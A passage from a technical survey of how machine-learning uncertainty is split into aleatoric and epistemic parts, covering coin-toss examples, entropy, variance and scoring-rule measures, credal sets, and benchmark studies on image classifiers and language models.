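One toss of the two-point coin reveals its bias. The first toss of the other coin reveals less, but there is always more to learn from further tosses. Mutual information is therefore a good guide for someone who can make only one toss, because it correctly favors the two-point coin. Measuring how far someone is from knowing the bias exactly requires a different quantity, one that counts the two-point belief as nearly complete knowledge.

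This explains why mutual information can be a good guide to which example to label next but a poor measure of ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion. In a March 2021 note, Andreas Kirsch labelled mutual information "epistemic uncertainty" but hypothesized that, for an ensemble, it is not generally useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

The axiom that the uniform belief represents the most ignorance also has a weakness, because whether a belief is uniform depends on which quantity one describes. Suppose someone considers every bias of a coin equally plausible. The chance of two heads in a row is the square of the bias, so they believe there is a 50% probability that this chance is below one quarter, whereas a uniform belief would give 25%. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is the same however one labels the possibilities.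 Sale and colleagues, who adopt the axiom, acknowledge that it is controversial in statistics and decision theory.

Jain and Bates (2025) defend mutual information in *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators*, calling it a popular and principled measure. But it requires a posterior that is hard to compute, so they propose a related measure based on the bootstrap, which retrains a model on random resamples of the data.

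### Should the two parts add up?

Wimmer and colleagues also question adding the two kinds of uncertainty. The true aleatoric uncertainty of a coin is a fixed property of the coin, but the aleatoric term in the formula is an average over what the learner believes, so the learner's ignorance affects both terms.

Suppose a coin is two-headed, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. A learner who doesn't know this starts from the uniform belief and updates exactly by Bayes' rule:

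| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 1 bit | 0.72 bit | 0.28 bit |
| After ten heads in ten tosses | 0.41 bit | 0.36 bit | 0.05 bit |

More tosses would remove all the remaining uncertainty, yet the formula classes 88% of it as aleatoric. The learner's posterior is exact, so poor approximation isn't the cause.

If the coin came from a factory that makes every bias equally often, then 0.36 bit is the average true aleatoric uncertainty of all the factory's coins that land heads ten times in a row. The learner's estimate is then right on average, although it is too high for this coin. Someone who chose the uniform belief because they knew nothing about the coin has no guarantee that the estimate is right on average. Wimmer and colleagues stress that these are different situations, although the same probability distribution represents both.

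Their argument against additivity is more general. Suppose ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty both start at their maximum of 1 bit, when the learner knows nothing. If total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, the aleatoric part must start at zero. But the true aleatoric uncertainty of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.47 bit. As the learner tosses the coin, epistemic uncertainty falls to zero and total uncertainty falls towards 0.47, so their difference should rise towards 0.47. Total minus epistemic uncertainty is then at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

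The entropy formula does not provide even this bound, since it gave 0.36 bit for a coin whose true value was zero. It can also give too low a value, such as 0.47 bit instead of 1 when a learner believes that a coin's probability of heads is either 10% or 90% but the coin is fair.

The argument depends on the disputed axiom, because it assumes that epistemic uncertainty is highest under complete ignorance and can then be as large as the total. Anyone who rejects the axiom can still treat total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. Wimmer and colleagues mention other ways to avoid the argument's conclusion, such as measuring the two parts on different scales. The important point in practice is that an aleatoric estimate also reflects the learner's ignorance. *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, 2025) cites a warning from Jiménez and colleagues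 that aleatoric estimates are meaningful only after epistemic uncertainty has been correctly shown to be low. This is hard to show if the measure of epistemic uncertainty is itself in doubt.

### What the measures did on trained networks

Wimmer and colleagues tested the measures on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, artificial images of rectangles, and points in a plane belonging to four classes. For the images they used two methods, an ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a Gaussian around its weights, and draws ten sets of weights from it. They repeated each experiment three times.

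They first varied how much of the training data they used, from 1% to 100%. If the aleatoric estimate were a lower bound, it should have risen towards the true value as the data increased. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, it started high and fell. Epistemic uncertainty mostly fell as expected, but it was low even when the networks had few examples and performed badly. The exception was the Laplace approximation on MNIST, which came closest to the expected pattern.

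The two-headed coin shows that an exact Bayesian learner's aleatoric estimate can also fall, so the decline doesn't show that the networks approximated the posterior badly. Most MNIST digits are easy for people to read, so their true aleatoric uncertainty is presumably close to zero, and the estimate has to fall if it starts high. An engineer with a small dataset therefore can't take a high aleatoric estimate as evidence that more data won't help.

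Wimmer and colleagues then shrank the images in steps. At a tenth of the original width and height, only about 3 by 3 pixels remain. Aleatoric uncertainty generally rose, as it should. Epistemic uncertainty stayed very low and almost constant even as accuracy collapsed, again except for the Laplace approximation on MNIST. They had expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat, because the boundaries between classes become harder to learn. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network trained on thousands of tiny images might estimate quite precisely how often each blur is a 3 or an 8, and low epistemic uncertainty would then be correct.

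In Wimmer and colleagues' experiment with rectangles, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depended heavily on the method used to estimate it. They trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them rectangles that were closer and closer to squares. Near-squares are ambiguous, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. It did in the ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation most of the increase was epistemic. They also showed the networks irregular polygons, which belong to neither class. The ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose, while with the Laplace approximation almost only the epistemic estimate rose. The Laplace approximation's total uncertainty was also about five times as high as the ensemble's.

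The formula was the same in both cases, so the differences must come from how the two methods represent belief. Wimmer's dissertation acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of such inconsistencies comes from the representation and how much from the measure. The coin examples involve no approximation, so they are better evidence against the formula than the experiments are.

### When networks learn shortcuts

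Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tried to reconcile the two sides by asking when trained networks resemble the two-point belief. They suspected that this happens when networks learn shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the grass around cows.

They sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three networks. In some versions they coloured the training images by class, so a network could ignore the digit's shape. They then tested the ensembles on images of zeros, which belonged to none of the classes.

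Without the colours, the ensembles' uncertainty varied widely from one zero to another, and the networks disagreed completely on only a few. When nearly all the training images were coloured, the networks were each confident about most of the zeros examined but chose different classes, so mutual information was close to its maximum and aleatoric uncertainty was close to zero. The zeros examined came from the fifth of predictions with the least confidence. Marking the class with a single coloured pixel had a similar but weaker effect. When every training image had such a pixel, the networks began to agree again as training continued.

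The zeros were equally unfamiliar in every version of the experiment. Using mutual information to detect unfamiliar images would have produced a strong warning with the networks that had learned the colour shortcut and a weak one with those that had not. The ensembles were very small and the task was artificial. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann do not claim that shortcuts are the only cause of such conflict, and they point out that if all the networks learn the same shortcut, they may not disagree at all.

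### Replacing entropy with variance

The simplest substitute applies the variance formula to classification. Sale and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If θ is the unknown probability of a class, then

total = average θ × (1 − average θ)

aleatoric = average of θ(1 − θ)

epistemic = variance of θ

They sum the results over the classes. For the uniform belief, the average of θ is 1/2 and the average of θ² is 1/3. Each of the two classes therefore has a total uncertainty of 1/4, of which 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 is aleatoric and 1/12 is epistemic. For the two-point belief, θ(1 − θ) is always zero, so the whole 1/4 is epistemic.

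Doubling the sums puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Belief about the bias | Entropy: aleatoric | Entropy: epistemic | Variance: aleatoric | Variance: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two-point, 0 or 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform, 30 to 70% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Uniform, 60 to 100% | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The last two rows now have the same epistemic uncertainty, so variance meets the requirement about moving a belief. But the main complaint remains, as Sale and colleagues acknowledge. Two thirds of the uncertainty in the uniform belief is still aleatoric, and the two-point belief still has the highest epistemic score.

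Using variance instead also has a drawback, at least for rare events. Suppose one engineer thinks the probability of failure is either 0.01% or 1%, and another thinks it is either 50% or 50.99%. The variances are identical, although the first engineer's two estimates differ by a factor of 100 and the second's barely differ. Mutual information is more than 60 times as high for the first engineer. It may therefore be reasonable for epistemic uncertainty to depend on where a belief lies, in which case the requirement that mutual information violates is doubtful.

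Treating classes separately can show which ones need more labelled data, whichever measure one uses. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on body scans of patients with melanoma, lymphoma or lung cancer and of people without tumours. For one scan, epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lymphoma and lung cancer. A hospital could then ask experts to label more examples of only those two diseases. An earlier paper, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), also weights classes by their importance.

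Variance and entropy performed almost identically as measures of overall uncertainty. In four tests of how well they detected unfamiliar images, their scores differed by at most 1.3 points out of 100. Satisfying the axiom thus had little effect on how inputs were ranked, which is what these tests measure.

### Letting the task choose the measure

The entropy and variance measures can both be derived from a proper scoring rule, a loss that forecasters minimize in expectation by reporting what they believe. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss given one's current belief. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss one would still expect after learning the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy formula, and squared error gives the variance formula. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring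 Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses this approach to develop new measures.

The parts add up by definition, because the recipe defines epistemic uncertainty as the difference between two expected losses. The aleatoric part can still be wrong for the coin at hand, because both losses are averages over the learner's belief.

Different losses can give very different answers. Suppose a gambler has to call heads or tails, and the loss is the chance of being wrong. With the uniform belief, the gambler will be wrong half the time. If they knew the bias, they would be wrong a quarter of the time on average, so half of the uncertainty is epistemic, compared with 28% under the entropy formula. If the gambler instead knows only that the bias is between 60% and 100%, they should call heads whatever its exact value, so the epistemic uncertainty for this task is zero.

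*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) argues for adjusting the measure to the prediction task in this way, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point in its subtitle, "One Size Does Not Fit All". If the measure depends on the task, a model no longer has a single epistemic uncertainty. Two teams can report different figures for the same ensemble and both be right, so a figure means little unless the team names its loss.

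No choice of loss will satisfy critics who argue from axioms. Whatever the loss, the uncertainty in the two-point belief is entirely epistemic, while part of the uncertainty in the uniform belief is aleatoric. Knowing which of the two coins one has removes all the loss, but the uniform belief includes coins whose flips remain uncertain even when their bias is known.

Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) use the same kind of loss but define the parts differently, according to Wimmer's dissertation. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of the true model, and any further loss by the trained model is epistemic. These definitions resolve the case of the straight line fitted to a noise-free curve. The true curve would make no errors, so all of the line's error is epistemic. But nobody can observe the true model's loss, so engineers have to estimate it, usually with the same imperfect networks.

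### Comparing models in pairs

Mutual information compares each network's prediction with the ensemble's average prediction. Schweighofer and colleagues object that people may not use that average as their prediction. According to Wimmer's dissertation, they argue that aleatoric uncertainty should be a property of the model that makes the prediction, and that different uses call for different measures. One of these measures is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of two networks drawn at random from the posterior.

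Suppose half the networks in a large ensemble give "cat" a probability of 90% and half give it 10%. The divergence between two networks from opposite halves is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or 2.54 bits. A random pair comes from opposite halves half the time, so the average divergence is 1.27 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for mutual information. The pairwise average measures how much worse the predictions will be if someone deploys one network and another is right.

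The uniform belief about a coin scores 0.72 bit by this measure, which makes half of its uncertainty epistemic. But the two-point belief scores infinity, because a network that is certain of heads gives tails zero probability. The measure has no upper limit, so a few overconfident networks can dominate the result. It is also further from what the axiomatic side wants, because it scores conflict even higher than mutual information does.

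### Giving up the single distribution

Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the problem may be using a probability distribution to represent ignorance at all. A uniform distribution over a coin's bias can mean that someone knows nothing about the coin, or that they know it came from a factory that makes every bias equally often. Some researchers instead represent ignorance with a credal set, a set of probability distributions without weights. With a credal set, someone who knows nothing about the coin says only that its bias is between 0 and 100%.

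This avoids averaging over a belief that nobody really holds. Instead of reporting 0.72 bit, the ignorant learner can say that the true aleatoric uncertainty is between 0 and 1 bit, which is all they know. The measures Hofman and colleagues propose cover both credal sets and second-order distributions.

The drawback is that a set doesn't show which of its members are more plausible. One stray network that predicts 1% widens the range as much as half the ensemble predicting 1% would, and an engineer who needs a single forecast has to add a rule for choosing one, such as preparing for the worst case. Wimmer and colleagues warn that such representations don't necessarily make it easier to split uncertainty into two parts. For example, researchers usually require a credal set to contain every mixture of its members, so a set that contains "always heads" and "always tails" must also contain every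 bias in between. The set then represents the two-point belief, held by someone who has ruled out all but those two coins, in exactly the same way as the belief of someone who has ruled out none.

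## Experiments on whether the two estimates separate

Researchers call the aleatoric and epistemic estimates disentangled when each responds only to its own source of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) tested only Monte Carlo dropout, and their results suggested that deep networks roughly achieve this. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) extended the formulas to three other methods: ensembles; DropConnect, which switches off single weights instead of whole units; and Flipout, which learns a spread for each weight and draws the weights at random.

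Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori first trained networks on a curve whose noise grows with x. The training examples ran from 0 to 10, and the test inputs continued to 15, where the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.5 times its value at 10. Beyond 10, the aleatoric estimates of the ensemble and of Flipout stayed flat. Those of a single ordinary network kept rising, but nothing in its training required that, so this may have been luck. They concluded that aleatoric estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

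They also trained networks to recognize eight emotions in photographs of faces, using labels from ten annotators per photograph. On the five test images with the most divided labels, the aleatoric probabilities mostly resembled the annotators' answers. The epistemic probabilities varied widely from one method to another, and Flipout produced no epistemic uncertainty. Five images chosen for their ambiguity can't show how well the two estimates separate, and it took a much larger study to answer that question.

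### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether the two estimates rank images in the same order, using a rank correlation where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

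On ImageNet, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A different decomposition gave similar results, and corrupting the images to add epistemic uncertainty hardly lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

Some correlation between the two estimates is expected, because ambiguous images are also underrepresented in ImageNet's training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used existing datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Its correlation with the methods' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attributed this much of the correlation between the two estimates to the data and the rest to the decomposition formulas.

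The figure of 0.45 can also be read less favorably. When Mucsányi and colleagues looked for the score that best predicted the annotators' disagreement, almost every method reached a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. Some epistemic estimates therefore tracked human disagreement about as well as any other estimate did, although they are not supposed to reflect it.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each estimate on the other's task. The epistemic estimates predicted annotator disagreement well, and the aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations that the estimates don't separate, because they compare each estimate with something outside the model. The evidence is still imperfect because corruptions such as blur make an image more ambiguous as well as less familiar, so a correct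 aleatoric estimate should also rise somewhat.

One pair of scores, the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of a plain network, did separate, with a correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training examples. It was best at detecting corrupted images and had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that combining separate estimators like these is a promising way to disentangle the two kinds of uncertainty.

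The Mahalanobis detector had been tuned on images with the same corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage disappeared when the severity rose by one level. The plain network's entropy, the other half of the pair, is not strictly an aleatoric estimate because it reflects total uncertainty. The pairing may therefore be usable for detecting certain unfamiliar images, but it does not solve the problem of estimating aleatoric uncertainty.

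Total uncertainty did better on the same benchmark. Most methods were about as good as a plain network at telling which of their predictions were wrong. On ImageNet, this ability stayed almost constant even when heavy corruption reduced accuracy to below 25%. On CIFAR-10 it declined along with accuracy, and on nine of the thirteen tasks the ranking of methods differed substantially between the two datasets. A model whose aleatoric–epistemic split is meaningless may therefore still suit an engineer who only needs to know when to distrust a prediction, but the engineer should test it on data like those it will be used on.

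### Why correlation proves little

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be highly correlated even when both are perfect. Suppose that in a set of 100 photographs, 45 are both clear and familiar, 45 are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, five are only ambiguous and five are only unfamiliar. Estimates that identified ambiguity and unfamiliarity without error would have a correlation of 0.8. Nor does a low correlation show that the estimates are accurate, since two sets of independent random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

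De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, prove that good estimates of correlated quantities must also correlate. They also describe high correlation on datasets like ImageNet as a sign of a well-calibrated model. This goes too far, because Mucsányi and colleagues had tried to measure how much correlation the data would produce and found much less than the estimates showed. Their figure of 0.45 is not a firm limit, though, because the annotators' labels contain many ties and some noise, both of which tend to lower a correlation. The true sources may therefore be more closely related than the labels suggest.

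De Jong and colleagues also show why it isn't enough to check that each estimate rises with its own source of uncertainty. Someone could report the total uncertainty for both estimates and still pass. A proper test must also check that each estimate stays constant when only the other source changes.

### Changing one source at a time

De Jong and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change only aleatoric uncertainty. In each experiment, they calculated how closely the average uncertainty estimates followed the loss of accuracy.

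Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error combines the four correlations. Write A and E for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and r(A, noise) for the correlation between A and the accuracy lost as label noise increases. Then

UDE = ¼ × ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, size) − 1| + |r(A, size)| + |r(E, noise)| )

A perfect score is 0. If total uncertainty serves as both estimates and follows accuracy exactly, the first two terms are 0 and the last two are 1, so the error is 0.5. Two estimates that respond to nothing also score 0.5, because the first two terms are 1 and the last two are 0. The expected score without any separation is therefore near 0.5.

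The table gives the average error over four datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of clothing, chemical measurements of wine, and recordings of brain activity. The first results column uses Kendall and Gal's approach for classification, which assigns a variance to each raw class score. The second uses the entropy formula.

| Method | Variances of class scores | Entropy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
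| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.590 | 0.434 |

The scores in the first column are all worse than 0.5, partly because of how this approach computes its final numbers. It takes the average class scores, adds random noise with the epistemic variance, converts the results into probabilities and computes their entropy. If the networks agree perfectly, the epistemic variance is zero and the result is the entropy of the average prediction. An ensemble whose members all assign equal probability to a photograph showing a cat or a dog would thus get 1 bit of "epistemic" uncertainty. Label noise makes predictions less confident, so it raises both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

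The entropy formula had a lower error, but it was still far from zero. Both estimates followed their own source well, and most of the error came from leakage between them. Flipout had the lowest average error, although its epistemic estimate on the faces had been zero. This may be because De Jong and colleagues trained Flipout with a prior, which favors keeping the weights uncertain, whereas Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had disabled it. Without a prior, the network can reduce its loss by shrinking the spread of each weight's distribution to zero, for much the same reason that evidential learning favors certainty.

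De Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate on CIFAR-10 rose as the networks received more data, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly found that it fell. Training length may explain some of the difference, because de Jong and colleagues gave networks with little data proportionally more passes through it. A network that sees the same few examples many times can memorize them and become overconfident, which would lower its aleatoric estimate. If so, the direction of the error depends partly on training length, which is unrelated to randomness in the data.

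The best result came from an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, which had an error of 0.248 with the entropy formula. Nearly all of this error came from one term, a correlation of 0.947 between the aleatoric estimate and the accuracy lost by removing data. The epistemic estimate closely followed the amount of data and barely correlated with label noise (0.015). This is the strongest evidence so far that the epistemic half of the split can work on a large dataset. However, to save computation, de Jong and colleagues used only four dataset sizes, four noise levels and one run. With four points, unrelated quantities often have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, so 0.015 is weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

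### When a perfect learner fails the test

Noisier data make the underlying quantity harder to learn, as the example of averaging noisy readings showed, but the test assumes that label noise leaves true epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Suppose an exact Bayesian learner starts from a flat belief and sees 100 labels for one kind of image. The table compares its epistemic uncertainty when all the labels are "cat" and when noise has divided them evenly between "cat" and "dog".

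| Epistemic measure | All 100 labels agree | Labels split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.00009 | 0.0024 |
| Mutual information | 0.0060 bit | 0.0070 bit |

The variance rises about 26-fold, as it should, while mutual information barely changes. On ImageNet, epistemic uncertainty measured by variance had a correlation of 0.635 with label noise, compared with 0.015 when measured by mutual information. The higher correlation counts as leakage in this test, but some of it may be the right response to worse data.

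The aleatoric estimate has a similar problem. For the two-headed coin, an exact learner's aleatoric estimate fell as it saw more tosses, so the learner would also fail the dataset-size test. The error score therefore shows whether people can take the two numbers at face value, which they need to know when deciding what to do, but it can't show whether a bad score is due to the networks or the formula.

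Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An epistemic estimate that rises by 1% in step with the noise gets the same penalty as one that rises tenfold. De Jong and colleagues averaged the estimates over whole datasets, so, as they acknowledge, a good score does not guarantee that the split is right for any particular image.

The error score also excludes unfamiliar inputs, which De Jong and colleagues tested separately. They left one class out of the training data and checked whether each estimate could be used to pick out its members. They expected the aleatoric estimate to do no better than guessing, which would score 50. When they split the uncertainty of ensembles with the entropy formula, the aleatoric estimate averaged 74.3 and the epistemic estimate 74.1. They suspect that the networks map new classes onto the same internal representations as familiar ones. The assumption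 that only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs has failed in several independent tests.

### Pretrained and newly trained networks

Engineers often take a network trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it for their own task. De Jong and colleagues tested this with an ensemble of three networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Its disentanglement error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Their main comparison gives 0.415 for ensembles trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so the gap may be smaller. Both leakage terms were above 0.9 in the pretrained ensemble, and its epistemic estimates were very small. All three networks started from the same pretrained weights, which probably limited how much they could disagree.

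In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) found a similar contrast with a test that does account for the size of the effect. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty. A ratio of 0.05 means that if aleatoric uncertainty doubles, epistemic uncertainty changes by 5%. For Bayesian networks with a simplified, "low-rank" posterior and all layers trained from scratch, the ratio was at most 0.04 when they measured epistemic uncertainty with mutual information. Two other kinds of network trained from scratch reached about 0.1 on photographs of clothing. When they instead froze a pretrained network and trained only a low-rank Bayesian final part, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83.

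Toure and Stephens's comparison does not isolate the training method as the cause, although they say it does, because the pretrained network also had a different architecture from the one trained from scratch. They also tested only whether label noise leaks into the epistemic estimate, and de Jong and colleagues found that leakage on ImageNet was worse in the other direction.

Toure and Stephens suggest that pretraining also accounts for much of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues reported, but the CIFAR-10 results don't fit this explanation. According to de Jong and colleagues, the benchmark used a pretrained network for ImageNet but trained its CIFAR-10 network from scratch, and the correlations were higher on CIFAR-10. Pretraining seems to make separation worse, but the two estimates can also be correlated in a network trained from scratch.

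### Real and artificial ambiguity

Random label noise is convenient because researchers know exactly how much they have added. Real ambiguity tends to concentrate in particular inputs, where it can be harder to distinguish from ignorance. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds on segmentation, comparing five methods on three datasets, each with a set of images that differed systematically from the training images.

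| | Artificial shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ambiguity | Blurred edges, three simulated annotators | Four human annotators | Researchers flipped some labels at random |
| Shifted images | New colours, shapes and positions | Nodules of another texture, or malignant instead of benign | Real streets instead of video-game streets |
| Do aleatoric estimates follow the ambiguity? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
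| Do epistemic estimates ignore it? | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Do epistemic estimates detect the shift? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do aleatoric estimates ignore the shift? | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Only partly | Mostly |

Kahl and colleagues concluded that separation works on simulated data but doesn't necessarily carry over to real data. The pattern across the columns suggests, more specifically, that separation depends on the kind of ambiguity in the images. The lung scans were the only images on which real people disagreed, mostly at the borders of the nodules, and the epistemic estimates often rose with the disagreement. The estimates separated better on the street scenes, which were realistic but had artificial ambiguity covering whole objects such as cars and roads. The label-noise experiments may therefore have tested a case in which the two estimates are easy to separate.

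The split was still useful for some purposes. Epistemic estimates were mostly better than total uncertainty at detecting shifted images, and their advantage grew with the ambiguity of the data. This makes sense, because total uncertainty also flags familiar images that are ambiguous.

Kahl and colleagues also tested which kind of uncertainty test-time augmentation captures. This method runs altered copies of an image through one network and compares the predictions. Researchers had claimed in two highly cited papers that it captures aleatoric uncertainty, and in another that it captures epistemic uncertainty, but they had not tested either claim. In the experiments, the method's epistemic estimate behaved much like an ensemble's, so Kahl and colleagues sided with the epistemic interpretation.

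### Questions with more than one right answer

Language models often face ambiguous questions, which have several acceptable answers. Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that uncertainty estimators for language models fail on such questions. They built two sets of ambiguous questions, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, and estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often the relevant facts occur together in a body of text.

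Tomov and colleagues also proved that different combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to the same optimal prediction, as Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*. Suppose someone asks a model which month a film came out, and it gives May and June a 50% chance each. The film may have opened in May in some countries and in June in others, or it may have opened everywhere in June and the model doesn't know. Nothing calculated from the 50–50 prediction alone can distinguish these cases.

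Mukherjee and colleagues divided the MAQA\* questions by their true ambiguity and measured how well each method's uncertainty picked out wrong answers. Each score is the chance, in percent, that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a right one. Semantic entropy, a popular method for language models, groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. The last row is the model Mukherjee and colleagues propose as a remedy.

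| Method | Low ambiguity | Medium | High ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 74 | 61 | 52 |
| Ensemble | 73 | 60 | 53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72 | 59 | 52 |
| Separate outputs | 76 | 71 | 65 |

The standard methods were hardly better than guessing on the most ambiguous questions. Some of this decline is unavoidable when answers are marked right or wrong against a single label. If a question has two equally good answers and the label records only one, a model that has learned both will be marked wrong half the time, and no measure of its epistemic uncertainty could predict when. But ambiguity can't explain the whole decline, because the proposed model still scored 65 on the same questions.

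### Training each estimate on its own target

Mukherjee and colleagues propose a remedy they call structural separation, which is to stop calculating both estimates from one prediction. Their main example is a credal concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people have labelled, such as whether a restaurant review is positive about the food, and then bases its final answer on them. The credal version predicts a credal set for each feature and uses the set's size as the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output gives the aleatoric uncertainty.

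The model reads text with a small pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. The aleatoric output is trained to match the entropy of the annotators' labels. If three of five annotators call a review's comment on the food positive and two mark it unknown, the target is 0.67 nats. The epistemic output is trained to predict how far the model's feature predictions are from the labels. The two outputs share no trainable weights, and an additional penalty discourages correlation between them.

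On five datasets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods and 0.58 to 0.63 for two earlier methods based on credal sets or similar intervals. Accuracy was slightly higher than for the other methods. The penalty was only partly responsible for the low correlations. Without it, the correlation on the restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23 across 24 runs.

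A low correlation between the two estimates is weak evidence that a method has separated them, and weaker still when training rewards low correlation. Mukherjee and colleagues accept this and check each estimate against a separate standard. On the restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with the entropy of the annotators' labels, compared with 0.41 for an ensemble. On the two sets of ambiguous questions, its correlation with true ambiguity was 0.45 and 0.42, compared with 0.25 and 0.21.

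The aleatoric output therefore seems to estimate ambiguity. This is unsurprising on the reviews, since it was trained to do so. The ambiguous questions would be a harder test if the model had not been trained on the answer distributions used to score it. Mukherjee and colleagues say in one place that it was not trained on them, but elsewhere describe the entropy of those distributions as the training signal, so it is unclear how independent the test was.

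This also suggests why the approach need not be bound by the result of Tomov and colleagues, which applies to anything calculated from the prediction alone. Annotators' disagreement adds information, much like the second label that Ahdritz and colleagues used. The standard methods did not learn from it in this way, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separate weights and how much from better labels.

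The epistemic output is harder to defend. Mukherjee and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the model's prediction and the true distribution, but they train the output on prediction errors. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a comment positive and 40% would not. A model that predicts exactly 60% has no epistemic uncertainty by their definition. But its prediction is off by 0.4 when the label is positive and by 0.6 when it isn't, an average of 0.48, so the epistemic output is trained to be well above zero when it should be zero. The penalty on correlation may counteract this by making the two outputs less correlated, but it doesn't correct the training target.

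The results for the epistemic estimate were also more modest. Its correlation with errors on the restaurant reviews was 0.35, compared with 0.28 for an ensemble. To show that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data, Mukherjee and colleagues report that the size of a training gradient fell from 0.687 to 0.646 when they quadrupled the data. But a gradient indicates how strongly training is still adjusting the network, not how uncertain the network is.

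Finally, they used the two estimates to sort 500 ambiguous questions into four groups, each with its own recommended action.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Action | Semantic entropy: questions (accuracy) | Separate outputs: questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Trust the answer | 198 (78%) | 119 (76%) |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 52 (61%) | 136 (66%) |
| Low | High | Ask a person to review | 53 (79%) | 127 (83%) |
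| High | High | Abstain | 197 (55%) | 118 (60%) |

Mukherjee and colleagues cite the even distribution of questions as evidence that the split is now useful for decisions. But each estimate divides the questions roughly in half, so the four groups will be about equal whenever the estimates are uncorrelated, even if both estimates are random. The order of the accuracies is the same for both methods. To show that the actions are right, someone would have to collect more data for the second group and find that its accuracy improves more than that of the third.

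### Rebalancing an existing ensemble

*JUCAL* (joint uncertainty calibration) makes a smaller change. It uses held-out examples to fit two constants that adjust the aleatoric and epistemic parts of a trained ensemble's uncertainty. Temperature scaling, the usual alternative, uses a single constant to make all predictions more or less confident.

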